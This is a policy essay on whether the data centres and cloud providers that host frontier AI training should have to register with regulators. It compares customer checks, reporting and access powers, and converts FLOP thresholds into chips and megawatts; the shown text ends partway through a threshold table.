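# Registering and Inspecting the Data Centres and Clouds that Host Frontier AI Training

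## Compute hosts and large training runs

Developers often train the largest AI models in data centres that belong to someone else. Compute is the processing capacity they use there. A compute host is any business that supplies space, power, machines or rented computing capacity to others, or that runs a data centre for itself. Much of what governments know about how the most capable models are trained comes from the developers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, doubted that such self-reporting would always be reliable. They proposed that governments also use the businesses that provide the compute, because these already hold billing records and usage data on their customers, roughly as banks hold records under anti-money-laundering rules.

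### What a large training run involves

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. The machines run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in the output, compute a small correction to every parameter, apply the corrections, and repeat the process with many more batches. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took.

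Legislators care about that total because bigger runs have tended to give more capable models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* how a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute increases. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Some important models fall far below both thresholds, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

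Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for the purpose. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit of comparison, and Google and Amazon have their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one at that speed would need about 3,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Fifty thousand of them would need about eight weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, a figure assumed here for illustration. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a job achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data, for repairs and for each other.

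Developers divide each batch of data, and usually the model itself, among thousands of accelerators, which must pool their results before starting the next step. The chips need a fast network because slow links would leave very expensive hardware idle while it waits. A cluster is a set of accelerators connected closely enough to work on one job. A large training run can be split across several data centres, as Google reported doing for its Gemini Ultra model, but each site still has a great many chips. Heim and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the constraint when they wrote in 2024, after Google's report, that large training runs require chips in the same physical place.

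### The businesses behind a run

Outsiders can seldom match a particular model to a particular data centre, but the site in Abilene, Texas, is an exception. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, a Russian trade report that relays Datacenter Dynamics, places the training of "Astra-6" there, which is presumably OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is the developer, while the cloud company Oracle owns the site's computing hardware, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres. A single training run can therefore involve two companies, and easily more.

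A landlord holds the land and, more importantly, the electricity supply. It leases sites by the megawatt on long terms. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts that TeraWulf recorded for a campus in Kentucky. The landlord decides who gets the site and on what terms, but may have nothing to do with the computers.

A colocation operator rents out space in a working data centre, with power and cooling, to customers who install their own machines. It controls the doors and the supply to each rack, but it usually has no login to anything in the racks. The landlord and the operator are often the same company, but they can be different companies, particularly where a developer wants a whole building to itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing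 Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the prospectus names Fluidstack, which Anthropic pays to develop and operate data centres on its behalf.

The machines in the racks may belong to yet another party. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, summarising Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Such an owner has a say over where the hardware goes if the lessee stops paying, but presumably not over what it computes. A law that put duties on "the owner of the chips" might therefore apply to a financing vehicle with no engineers.

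A cloud provider rents out capacity on machines it controls, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It assigns machines to customers, meters their use and can suspend an account. It may own both the chips and the building, or neither. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* describes a six-year contract under which the cloud firm TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD accelerators, spread over several data centres. TensorWave had planned to lease up to 650 megawatts from a landlord, Fermi, near Amarillo in Texas, but that lease fell through shortly before the OpenAI contract. OpenAI contracted for computing capacity, and TensorWave was responsible for finding the buildings.

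The labels do not always fit. ServerNews notes that some of Oracle's customers bring their own hardware. Under those contracts, Oracle's service is much closer to colocation than to cloud computing.

A reseller buys capacity from a host and sells it on. Clear public examples at the frontier are hard to find. The nearest are sites where one cloud company is the customer of another. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of a CoreWeave site called Helios and of an Nscale site at Sines in Portugal. Microsoft might use that capacity for its own models or sell it to its own customers. If Microsoft sells the Sines capacity, Nscale has no direct relationship with the organisation whose job is running on its chips.

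The developer, at the end of the chain, contracts for capacity and decides what to run and where. It owns the code, the training data and the finished model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software to divide its work among several kinds of chip at several cloud providers. A single host may therefore run only part of a developer's work.

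One company can fill all of these roles. Meta, for example, both owns and uses the hardware at its largest sites. Heim and colleagues count such in-house operations as compute providers so that a developer cannot avoid a rule by labelling its usage internal or by declining to call itself a customer.

### Who owns and who rents

Epoch AI covers 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. The table lists the five largest sites by IT power and gives their computing power in H100 equivalents.

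| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents | Hardware owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

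For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates the figures from satellite images, permits and company announcements, and the order at the top is uncertain. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. That chart, updated on 6 November, still had New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The higher figure in the table appears to be newer.

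No row shows the size of a training run. Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and several customers or jobs can share a site. Developers also use their chips for other work, especially to answer paying customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took about two thirds or more. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the capacity.

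Google and Meta build for their own AI laboratories, although Google also sells capacity to Anthropic. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, develops its own Grok models at Colossus 2 and rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The contracts run into 2029 and could be worth up to $120.5 billion. But Tom's Hardware notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so one of the world's largest clusters could then change occupants in about three months.

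Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that rents. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it also uses smaller ones. The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026) describes a $45 billion agreement from August for capacity at Nscale's West Virginia campus, as well as talks about a second building of 460 megawatts.

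But the form of the renting is changing. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. The first of these facilities opened this year. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early discussions about up to a gigawatt more, which Anthropic would rent directly from a data-centre developer. When an AI developer leases its own chips and houses them in someone else's building instead of renting cloud capacity, it no longer goes through a cloud provider, and most proposals for checking customers are designed for cloud providers.

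OpenAI rents from Oracle, Microsoft and, from 2027, TensorWave. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The 10 gigawatts must be planned capacity, since the largest site now running is about an eighth of that size. OpenAI also has campuses of its own. In November 2026 it made public commitments about "the campuses we own and operate", in a press release quoted in Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework*.

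Most of this is known only because companies chose to announce it or had to disclose it to investors. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but they don't always show who owns or uses the chips, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology.

### Registration, reporting, customer checks and access

Public debate about regulating compute tends to run together four measures that a legislature can adopt separately.

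To register, a host gives the regulator its name, its owners, and the location and size of its sites. It does this once and then keeps the entry up to date. A licence is a much heavier requirement, because the business must wait for permission. The two are easy to confuse. Heim and colleagues raise "chartering or registration" only in a footnote, and their example, the bank charter, is a licence, since an American firm may not take federally insured deposits without one.

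Reporting means that a host sends the regulator information about activity at its sites, either on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as a customer starting a very large training run. A host can be registered for years without reporting any of this.

Customer checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) checks, require the host to find out who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. The host can keep this information to itself. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases it should, handing records over only when existing law requires it, for instance under a warrant. Some of the confusion between customer checks and reporting to the government probably goes back to the 2023 executive order, which called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models. People came to speak of the two requirements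 as one policy.

Access powers let the regulator demand documents or answers by binding written notice, or enter and inspect a site. A host does not have to do anything until the regulator uses these powers, and a legislature can extend them to businesses that are not on any register.

A law can go further and require hosts to meet security standards or cut off customers who break the rules. But the businesses in the chain differ in how well they can carry out even the four basic measures. A landlord can easily register a site and state its megawatts, but it may know nothing about the jobs inside. A cloud provider, if there is one, can do nearly everything. A reseller may know the customer, while the host above it knows the machines. A developer that runs its own data centre has no outside customer to check. This leaves open which duties each business should owe a regulator.

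## Whether hosts should have to register

The researchers who have written most about compute hosts argue for customer checks, record keeping and reporting, but rarely for a register. But a regulator can't impose those duties or check compliance without a list of the businesses they apply to. The case for registration therefore depends mostly on whether hosts can give a regulator useful information that developers can't or won't.

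In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer whose use approached a set amount of compute. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would verify the customer's incorporation, directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it). It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and watch for usage that did not fit the answer. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example by appearing on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

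Export controls were the immediate reason for proposing customer checks. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one, and in 2023 no American cloud company had to find out who was renting. But Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know who was developing frontier AI. They cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and nobody knew the exact number. A register would show how many there were in one country, which customer checks could help establish only indirectly.

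Heim and colleagues widened the proposal a few months later and gave providers four roles. As securers, providers protect buildings, hardware and networks to prevent model theft. As record keepers, they retain data on who used how much compute, so investigators can trace an accident or a crime back to a developer. As verifiers, they check what customers tell them about their identity and their work. As enforcers, they slow or cut off a customer who breaks a rule.

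Providers are readier for some of these roles than for others. They already keep the records for billing, and they already suspend accounts. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunists but not a persistent, well-resourced expert. Providers can verify a customer's identity and the size and general type of a big job, but they can't currently confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code or data.

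Heim and colleagues also wanted somebody to supervise the providers, with spot checks and possibly licences. The 2023 executive order had taken a first step by requiring companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of their largest clusters. That requirement was close to a register, but it ended when the order was revoked.

### A second source

The best argument for involving hosts is that a regulator who hears about a training run only from the developer has nothing to check that account against. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the developer tells the provider what it is using the machines for, and the provider compares this with the use it has measured and flags the case if the two don't match. Their example is a customer who says it is training several small models when it might be training one model large enough to trigger a legal duty.

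Suppose a developer rents the 50,000 H100s from the previous section's example, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP in eight weeks, and declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run accounts for less than a third of the likely total, so the regulator has a reason to ask about the rest.

Unfortunately, a host's compute total can exceed the developer's declared figure for many honest reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Developers also do many trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use during development is perhaps two to four times the compute of the training run. If both effects apply, the host's total could be three to six times the declared figure even if the developer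 reported honestly. Serving customers from the same machines would raise the total further.

So a host's report is a poor way to settle whether a run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 1.1 × 10²⁵, which fall on either side of the EU's threshold. It is much better for cruder questions. It can show that a developer who has declared nothing rented enough capacity for a very large run. It can also show that a developer did not cross the threshold, if all the chips the company had access to could not have reached it even when running at full capacity for the whole period.

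But that second inference requires the regulator to add up the company's capacity at every host it uses. Anthropic, for example, divides its work among several cloud providers, and a developer could deliberately split a project to avoid detection, much as people split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch this, but noted that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. A regulator can add up the capacity without that difficulty if it knows who all the hosts are. This seems to be the best reason to have a register rather than rely on customer checks by whichever large cloud companies are willing.

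A similar calculation works for a whole data centre. The operator subtracts the verified computing use from the total its chips could have done, and shows that the remainder is too small for a prohibited run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of this method as medium and estimates that it needs less than a year of work.

All of this assumes that the host is independent of the developer, which often isn't the case. Heim and colleagues concede that a host and developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners, and they cite the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. At four of the five largest sites in the previous section's table, the host is a developer or one of these close partners. SpaceXAI would have little reason to cover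 up for Anthropic, its tenant and competitor at Colossus 2. But Meta is its own host at Prometheus, and even Oracle, at Abilene, will hesitate to report a customer as large as OpenAI.

Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep hosts independent of their customers, and limits on the partnerships themselves. These might help with Amazon and Microsoft, but they would not create a second source at Prometheus, where Meta is both host and developer and any report from the host is the developer's own declaration. A register would still give the regulator the site's location and capacity, which outsiders can compare with satellite images and the electricity supply. That would show the most that Meta could have trained there, but little else.

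### Duties on developers alone

Legislators have mostly chosen to regulate developers rather than hosts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Unless the developer successfully argues that the model is harmless despite its size, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate that model as posing systemic risk.

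California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release, and they must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. They do not have to announce a training run. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made the operators of large clusters check their customers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and the legislature left that requirement out of SB 53.

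New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also requires large developers, but not the companies that house the machines used for training, to register with the state.

This approach has considerable advantages. The developer chooses what to train, knows the real FLOP count, and is the only party that can test the model or change it. Placing the duties on developers also avoids burdening thousands of ordinary hosting businesses. A host could never replace the developer as a source of information, since it knows almost nothing about a model's abilities. Heim and colleagues present their own scheme as an addition to regulating developers.

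The EU, California and New York laws don't give regulators a routine account from anyone other than the developer of where a training run took place or how many chips it used. Under the EU rule, a company that decides its run stayed just below 10²⁵ FLOP sends no notification, so the Commission has no figures to check. The Commission can still designate the model, but this power is much less useful if the company keeps the model for internal use than if it sells it. When a developer does send a notification, the FLOP figure comes from its own logs. The Commission can request more information, but if it asks only the developer, it still relies on the developer's account. In California and New York, officials can compare a developer's published framework with its published reports, but the developer writes both.

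How much this matters depends on the developer. A large company that sells its models has investors, employees who might talk (SB 53 protects whistleblowers), and a product from which outsiders can roughly estimate the compute. It also risks penalties for false statements. Lying about a training run would therefore be quite dangerous for it. The rules for developers are weakest against a company the regulator has never heard of, or a foreign one that rents capacity under another name. In those cases, the host is likely to be the only available witness.

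### What the companies asked for

The US government made two relevant proposals in 2024, and the industry responded to them very differently. Neither proposal was for a register in the strict sense, so the responses are only indirect evidence of what hosts would think of one.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American infrastructure-as-a-service providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. It objected to the vague scope, the cost, and the lack of evidence that identity checks would work. If the department kept a reporting duty, the coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on their customers' own certifications about AI models. Providers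 would then only repeat what developers told them, which would remove most of their value as a second source.

BSA (2024), a software trade association that includes Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, was more supportive. It agreed that customer checks can play an important role if they focus on the most capable models, and it suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as the reporting threshold. But it wanted customers to be responsible for the reporting. It said that providers often lack the information and that sharing it might violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits what providers may disclose about their customers.

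Amazon Web Services also opposed the January proposal as drafted, warning about "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). But cloud companies did not all agree. Egan and Heim point out that Microsoft had publicly called for customer checks on advanced AI in 2023.

The second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (September 2024), would have required companies to report large models and large computing clusters under the 2023 executive order. Here the industry mostly argued about the details. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought quarterly reports unjustified and asked for annual ones. CCIA, a trade association for internet and technology companies, asked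 in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. It also wanted a company with nothing new to report to be able to confirm that a cluster was still running without filling in the whole form again, which is very nearly how a register works.

### Objections and replies

**Frontier developers are few, and governments already know who they are.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and regards this as an advantage because such a small group is easy to supervise. He also points out that until recently governments learned of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Officials can know that Anthropic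 exists without knowing what it is training this month or which of its suppliers is hosting the training.

Still, the objection has some force against even a well-drafted register. A list of hosts is an indirect way to find developers who are already well known, and a regulator could start with Epoch AI's free list of data centres. Registration would confirm who owns the large sites and produce a proper list of the mid-sized ones, which outsiders have had less reason to look for.

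**Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do**, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*. Developers can now get more out of a trained model during inference, when it answers requests, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. They can also connect it to tools and memory, or compress it until it runs on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute on each answer. The second model would fall below the EU, California and New York thresholds.

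This is a bigger problem for the existing laws on developers, which are based on the number of operations in a training run, than for a register of hosts. A register can be based on a cluster's size in chips or megawatts, which is the same whether its owner uses it to train a model or to answer questions. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first screen, and he notes that the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference.

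Improvements in efficiency are a more serious problem. If developers can train a worrying model on a small cluster, the regulator must either register many more hosts or miss some of the runs it cares about. Egan and Heim accepted that their threshold might have to fall for this reason. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. A register of data centres would also be of little use against models that people can train at home.

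Developers are not behaving as though large clusters were about to stop mattering. Anthropic, for example, has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of future leases. But this shows only that the company expects large amounts of compute to remain valuable. Smaller models might also be dangerous. A register based on a fixed FLOP figure would probably become outdated. One based on capacity needs periodic review, and a legislature could repeal it if large clusters stopped mattering.

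**The burden falls on businesses that pose no risk themselves.** The Internet Infrastructure Coalition had good reason to complain about the January 2024 proposal. The proposal's definition of an IaaS product included any service on which customers could run "software that is not predefined", and the Coalition showed that a broad reading might cover blog hosting. The government expected an identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a review.

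Banks' customer reviews are an uncertain guide to reviews of cloud accounts, and registration involves no customer reviews. The closest estimate is the government's, from September 2024, that reporting on clusters would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA called this a vast underestimate but gave no figure of its own. If the true figure were ten times that, each company would need roughly two full-time employees. That would be a trivial expense for a company with a billion-dollar cluster, but it could hurt a small web host.

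Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because customers tend to use either very little compute or a huge amount, so a high threshold would affect only a few rich companies. Their comparison with banking is less reassuring than they intended, because duties on intermediaries can grow a great deal once they exist. They report that US financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

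As for fairness, the law regularly puts duties on businesses because of what they can see or stop. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which check passengers' identities, as a precedent. BSA's alternative of making the customer report works well for honest customers, but the main worry is dishonest ones. Still, a landlord can't see what a cloud provider sees, and a law that demanded the same information from both would be unfair to the landlord. The fairness objection is therefore a good one against broad definitions and uniform duties, but it has little force against asking the owner of a very large site for its name, address and capacity.

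The Coalition doubted that identity checks would be effective. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that checks on foreign cloud customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors. That finding concerned cyberattacks, for which a criminal may need only a few cheap servers and a false name. According to Egan and Heim, a customer who wants thousands of accelerators usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which makes it harder to stay anonymous.

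**Hosts may move abroad.** Heim and colleagues admit that a country acting alone could push compute providers and their customers towards places with lighter rules. Some governments might encourage this, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

A customer, though, can take its next contract to another country much more easily than a host can move a campus with several hundred megawatts of power. But customers leave to avoid scrutiny of themselves, and it is hard to imagine a developer abandoning a cloud provider because the provider had told a ministry where its buildings are. Builders of new sites can choose their country, but the price and availability of electricity probably matter far more to them than having to register. The threat of relocation is therefore mainly an argument against strict customer checks in one country alone.

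Amazon's submission also warned that customers might move to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning machines on their own premises. Any rule that applied only to cloud providers would give them an incentive to do so, and Anthropic has begun leasing its own chips for ordinary commercial reasons. A register that covered every large site, including those that developers run for themselves, would remove that incentive.

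Heim and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies could also restrict chip exports to countries without adequate oversight. They acknowledge that this might damage the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies kept their lead in advanced chips.

**A central register is a target for spies.** This objection applies to any register, because no government can promise that its files are safe. CCIA noted that the September 2024 proposal would have had companies submit highly sensitive information by email. It asked for a secure method, limits on what the government collected, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BSA similarly said that hosts become more attractive targets if they store customer information for longer than necessary.

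The damage from a leak depends on what the register contains. A foreign intelligence service can already find the largest sites on satellite images and many of their owners in company filings. It would learn much more from a file that showed which developer used which building, when a training run was due to finish, and how the site was guarded. The regulator should hold only owners, locations and capacity centrally, and leave customer records with the hosts until it has a reason to ask for them. Heim and colleagues lean towards a similar approach, and suggest that providers might report usage only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

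The drawback is that the cross-check becomes slower, and it fails if the host has deleted the records before anyone asks for them. The January 2024 proposal would have made providers keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. BSA wanted a maximum of 90 days. Under that limit, if a developer closed its account when training ended and the model was discovered six months later, the host might no longer have any record of who the customer was.

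## Choosing the size at which registration applies

A register of hosts needs a size threshold, because without one every small web host would have to join. A legislature could base the threshold on a site's capacity, the size of a training run, or the amount of computing that one customer rents. Different people know these quantities, and they learn them at different times. One formula converts between them accurately enough to show what each choice would cover.

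### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The formula is:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the largest number of operations one chip can do in a second. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 per cent utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

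If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, the 29,000 chips need about 41 megawatts. The chip itself draws up to half of the 1.4 kilowatts, and the rest is its share of the server, network and storage. With cooling and other overheads, the whole site draws between 49 and 61 megawatts.

These inputs can vary. At 30 per cent utilisation the same run needs 39,000 chips, and a developer who can wait 200 days needs only half as many as one who wants the model in 100. Any site could eventually complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so setting a capacity threshold means judging how long a developer would be prepared to wait. With 750 H100s, the run would take more than ten years, and the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

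The same run needs much less power on newer chips. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100, does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the same 16-bit format, so the run needs about 11,600 chips for 100 days. At an assumed 2 kilowatts each, they draw 23 megawatts instead of 41. Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate Abilene are 824 megawatts and the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. That is about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, which gives a similar 24 megawatts for this run.

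### Sites, runs and rentals

**The capacity of a site** is the easiest of the three to measure. The operator and even a landlord who has never seen the computers know the site's megawatts from its electrical design. They know the figure long before the chips arrive, because they have to arrange the power supply. Outsiders can check it roughly from satellite images.

If registration depends on a data centre's power capacity, the law must define that capacity. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) uses "rated IT load", defined as the maximum electrical power available for the IT equipment in the data centre. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026) describes the same term as the power supply to installed equipment during normal operation. A half-empty hall with 12 megawatts available might count as 12 megawatts under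 the bill and 6 under the policy paper. The bill's definition suits a register better because the figure is fixed before customers move in and does not change with their workload.

A threshold based only on power would also cover many sites without AI chips, such as those running a bank's payroll servers. The UK government accepts this because its bill is about outages. Its policy paper cites two data centres that failed in a heatwave in July 2022, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. An AI register could add a condition that the site houses accelerators, or that its operator intends it to. A landlord may have to ask its tenant, who can easily answer.

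A capacity threshold also misses small but worrying runs. The 2023 US executive order (Federal Register, 2023) set a lower compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A run of that size takes about 29 H100s for 100 days and draws only tens of kilowatts. A register that included every site able to host one would be enormous, so regulators will have to find such models through their developers.

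The UK bill partly addresses the problem of small but important sites. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department responsible for the bill, conceded that capacity was only a proxy. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records him saying that separate powers over critical suppliers would partly cover highly critical data centres below the threshold. A compute regulator could have a similar power to add a named site to its register, giving its reasons.

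**The size of a training run** is the measure closest to what legislators care about, and a threshold based on it would cover only hosts that had housed a large run. But only the developer knows the figure. It can state a planned total at the start and the true total when training ends. A host would need its customer's FLOP count to find out whether it had to register, and it might not get that count until after the customer had left.

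Training compute is also an unreliable guide to which models are most capable. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass over text, and got larger gains from it.

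Suppose a legislature had set its threshold in the spring of 2025 at the training compute of OpenAI's largest model at the time, much as Egan and Heim recommended in 2023 with GPT-4 as the benchmark. GPT-5 is estimated to have used less compute than that model, so it would have fallen below the threshold. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so this is uncertain, and Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. A threshold set well below both models would have caught both, so the lesson is mainly to leave a margin. But a legislature that relies on each generation using more compute than the last can miss an important model the first time one uses less. A threshold based on data centre capacity does not have this weakness, because OpenAI needed very large sites in either case.

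During post-training with reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing these attempts can take a large share of the compute, and on the chips it looks like answering customers' requests. Any law based on run size also needs to state whether the compute used for these attempts counts, as SB 53 does for later fine-tuning.

**The amount one customer rents** appears in the contract, so the host knows it at signing, usually well before training begins. In November 2026, the US government chose this kind of trigger for its export rule on remote access to chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power explained below. Indirect access through an intermediary counts,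 and the rule can apply to chips already installed if their use changes (National Law Review, 2026).

TPP measures speed, so a company that rents 700 H100s stays under the threshold however long it keeps them. This simplification is reasonable because 700 chips would get through a frontier run slowly. A more awkward ambiguity is whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a host's customers combined. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes compute provided to "companies" in restricted countries, whereas the National Law Review refers to access for "a company". If the plural means that customers are counted together, a host renting 400 H100s to each of two Chinese customers would exceed the threshold. A statute with a rental trigger should state whether it adds customers together.

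A rental trigger works well for deciding which customers a host must check, but it is less suitable for registration. It would miss developers that own their data centres and customers that bring their own hardware and rent only space and power. It would also needlessly bring a host onto the register when a customer rents thousands of chips for weather forecasting. The register would be unstable too, because a customer can leave while the cluster remains. Anthropic, for example, could leave Colossus 2 within months.

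Site capacity is therefore the best basis for registration. The developer's duties can depend on the size of the training run, and checks on customers can depend on how much they rent.

### Existing thresholds in common units

Legislators have already set several size thresholds for data centres and clusters, for different purposes. The lowest is in the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to publish energy data. The UK bill has a general threshold of 1 megawatt and a higher one of 10 megawatts for "enterprise" data centres, whose sole purpose is to serve the business that owns or manages them. The government kept both figures in its policy paper of March 2026.

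Senator Markey's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts. The 2023 U.S. executive order on AI covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second.

The table converts these lines assuming, as above, 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. The Senate bill counts the power of the whole facility, so its row allows for overheads of 20 to 50 per cent. The 2023 line has two rows because the order did not specify a number format.

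| Threshold | H100s | IT power (megawatts) | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting, 500 kW | 360 | 0.5 | 8,200 |
| UK bill, 1 MW | 710 | 1 | 4,100 |
| US export rule, 12,000,000 TPP | 750 | 1.1 | 3,900 |
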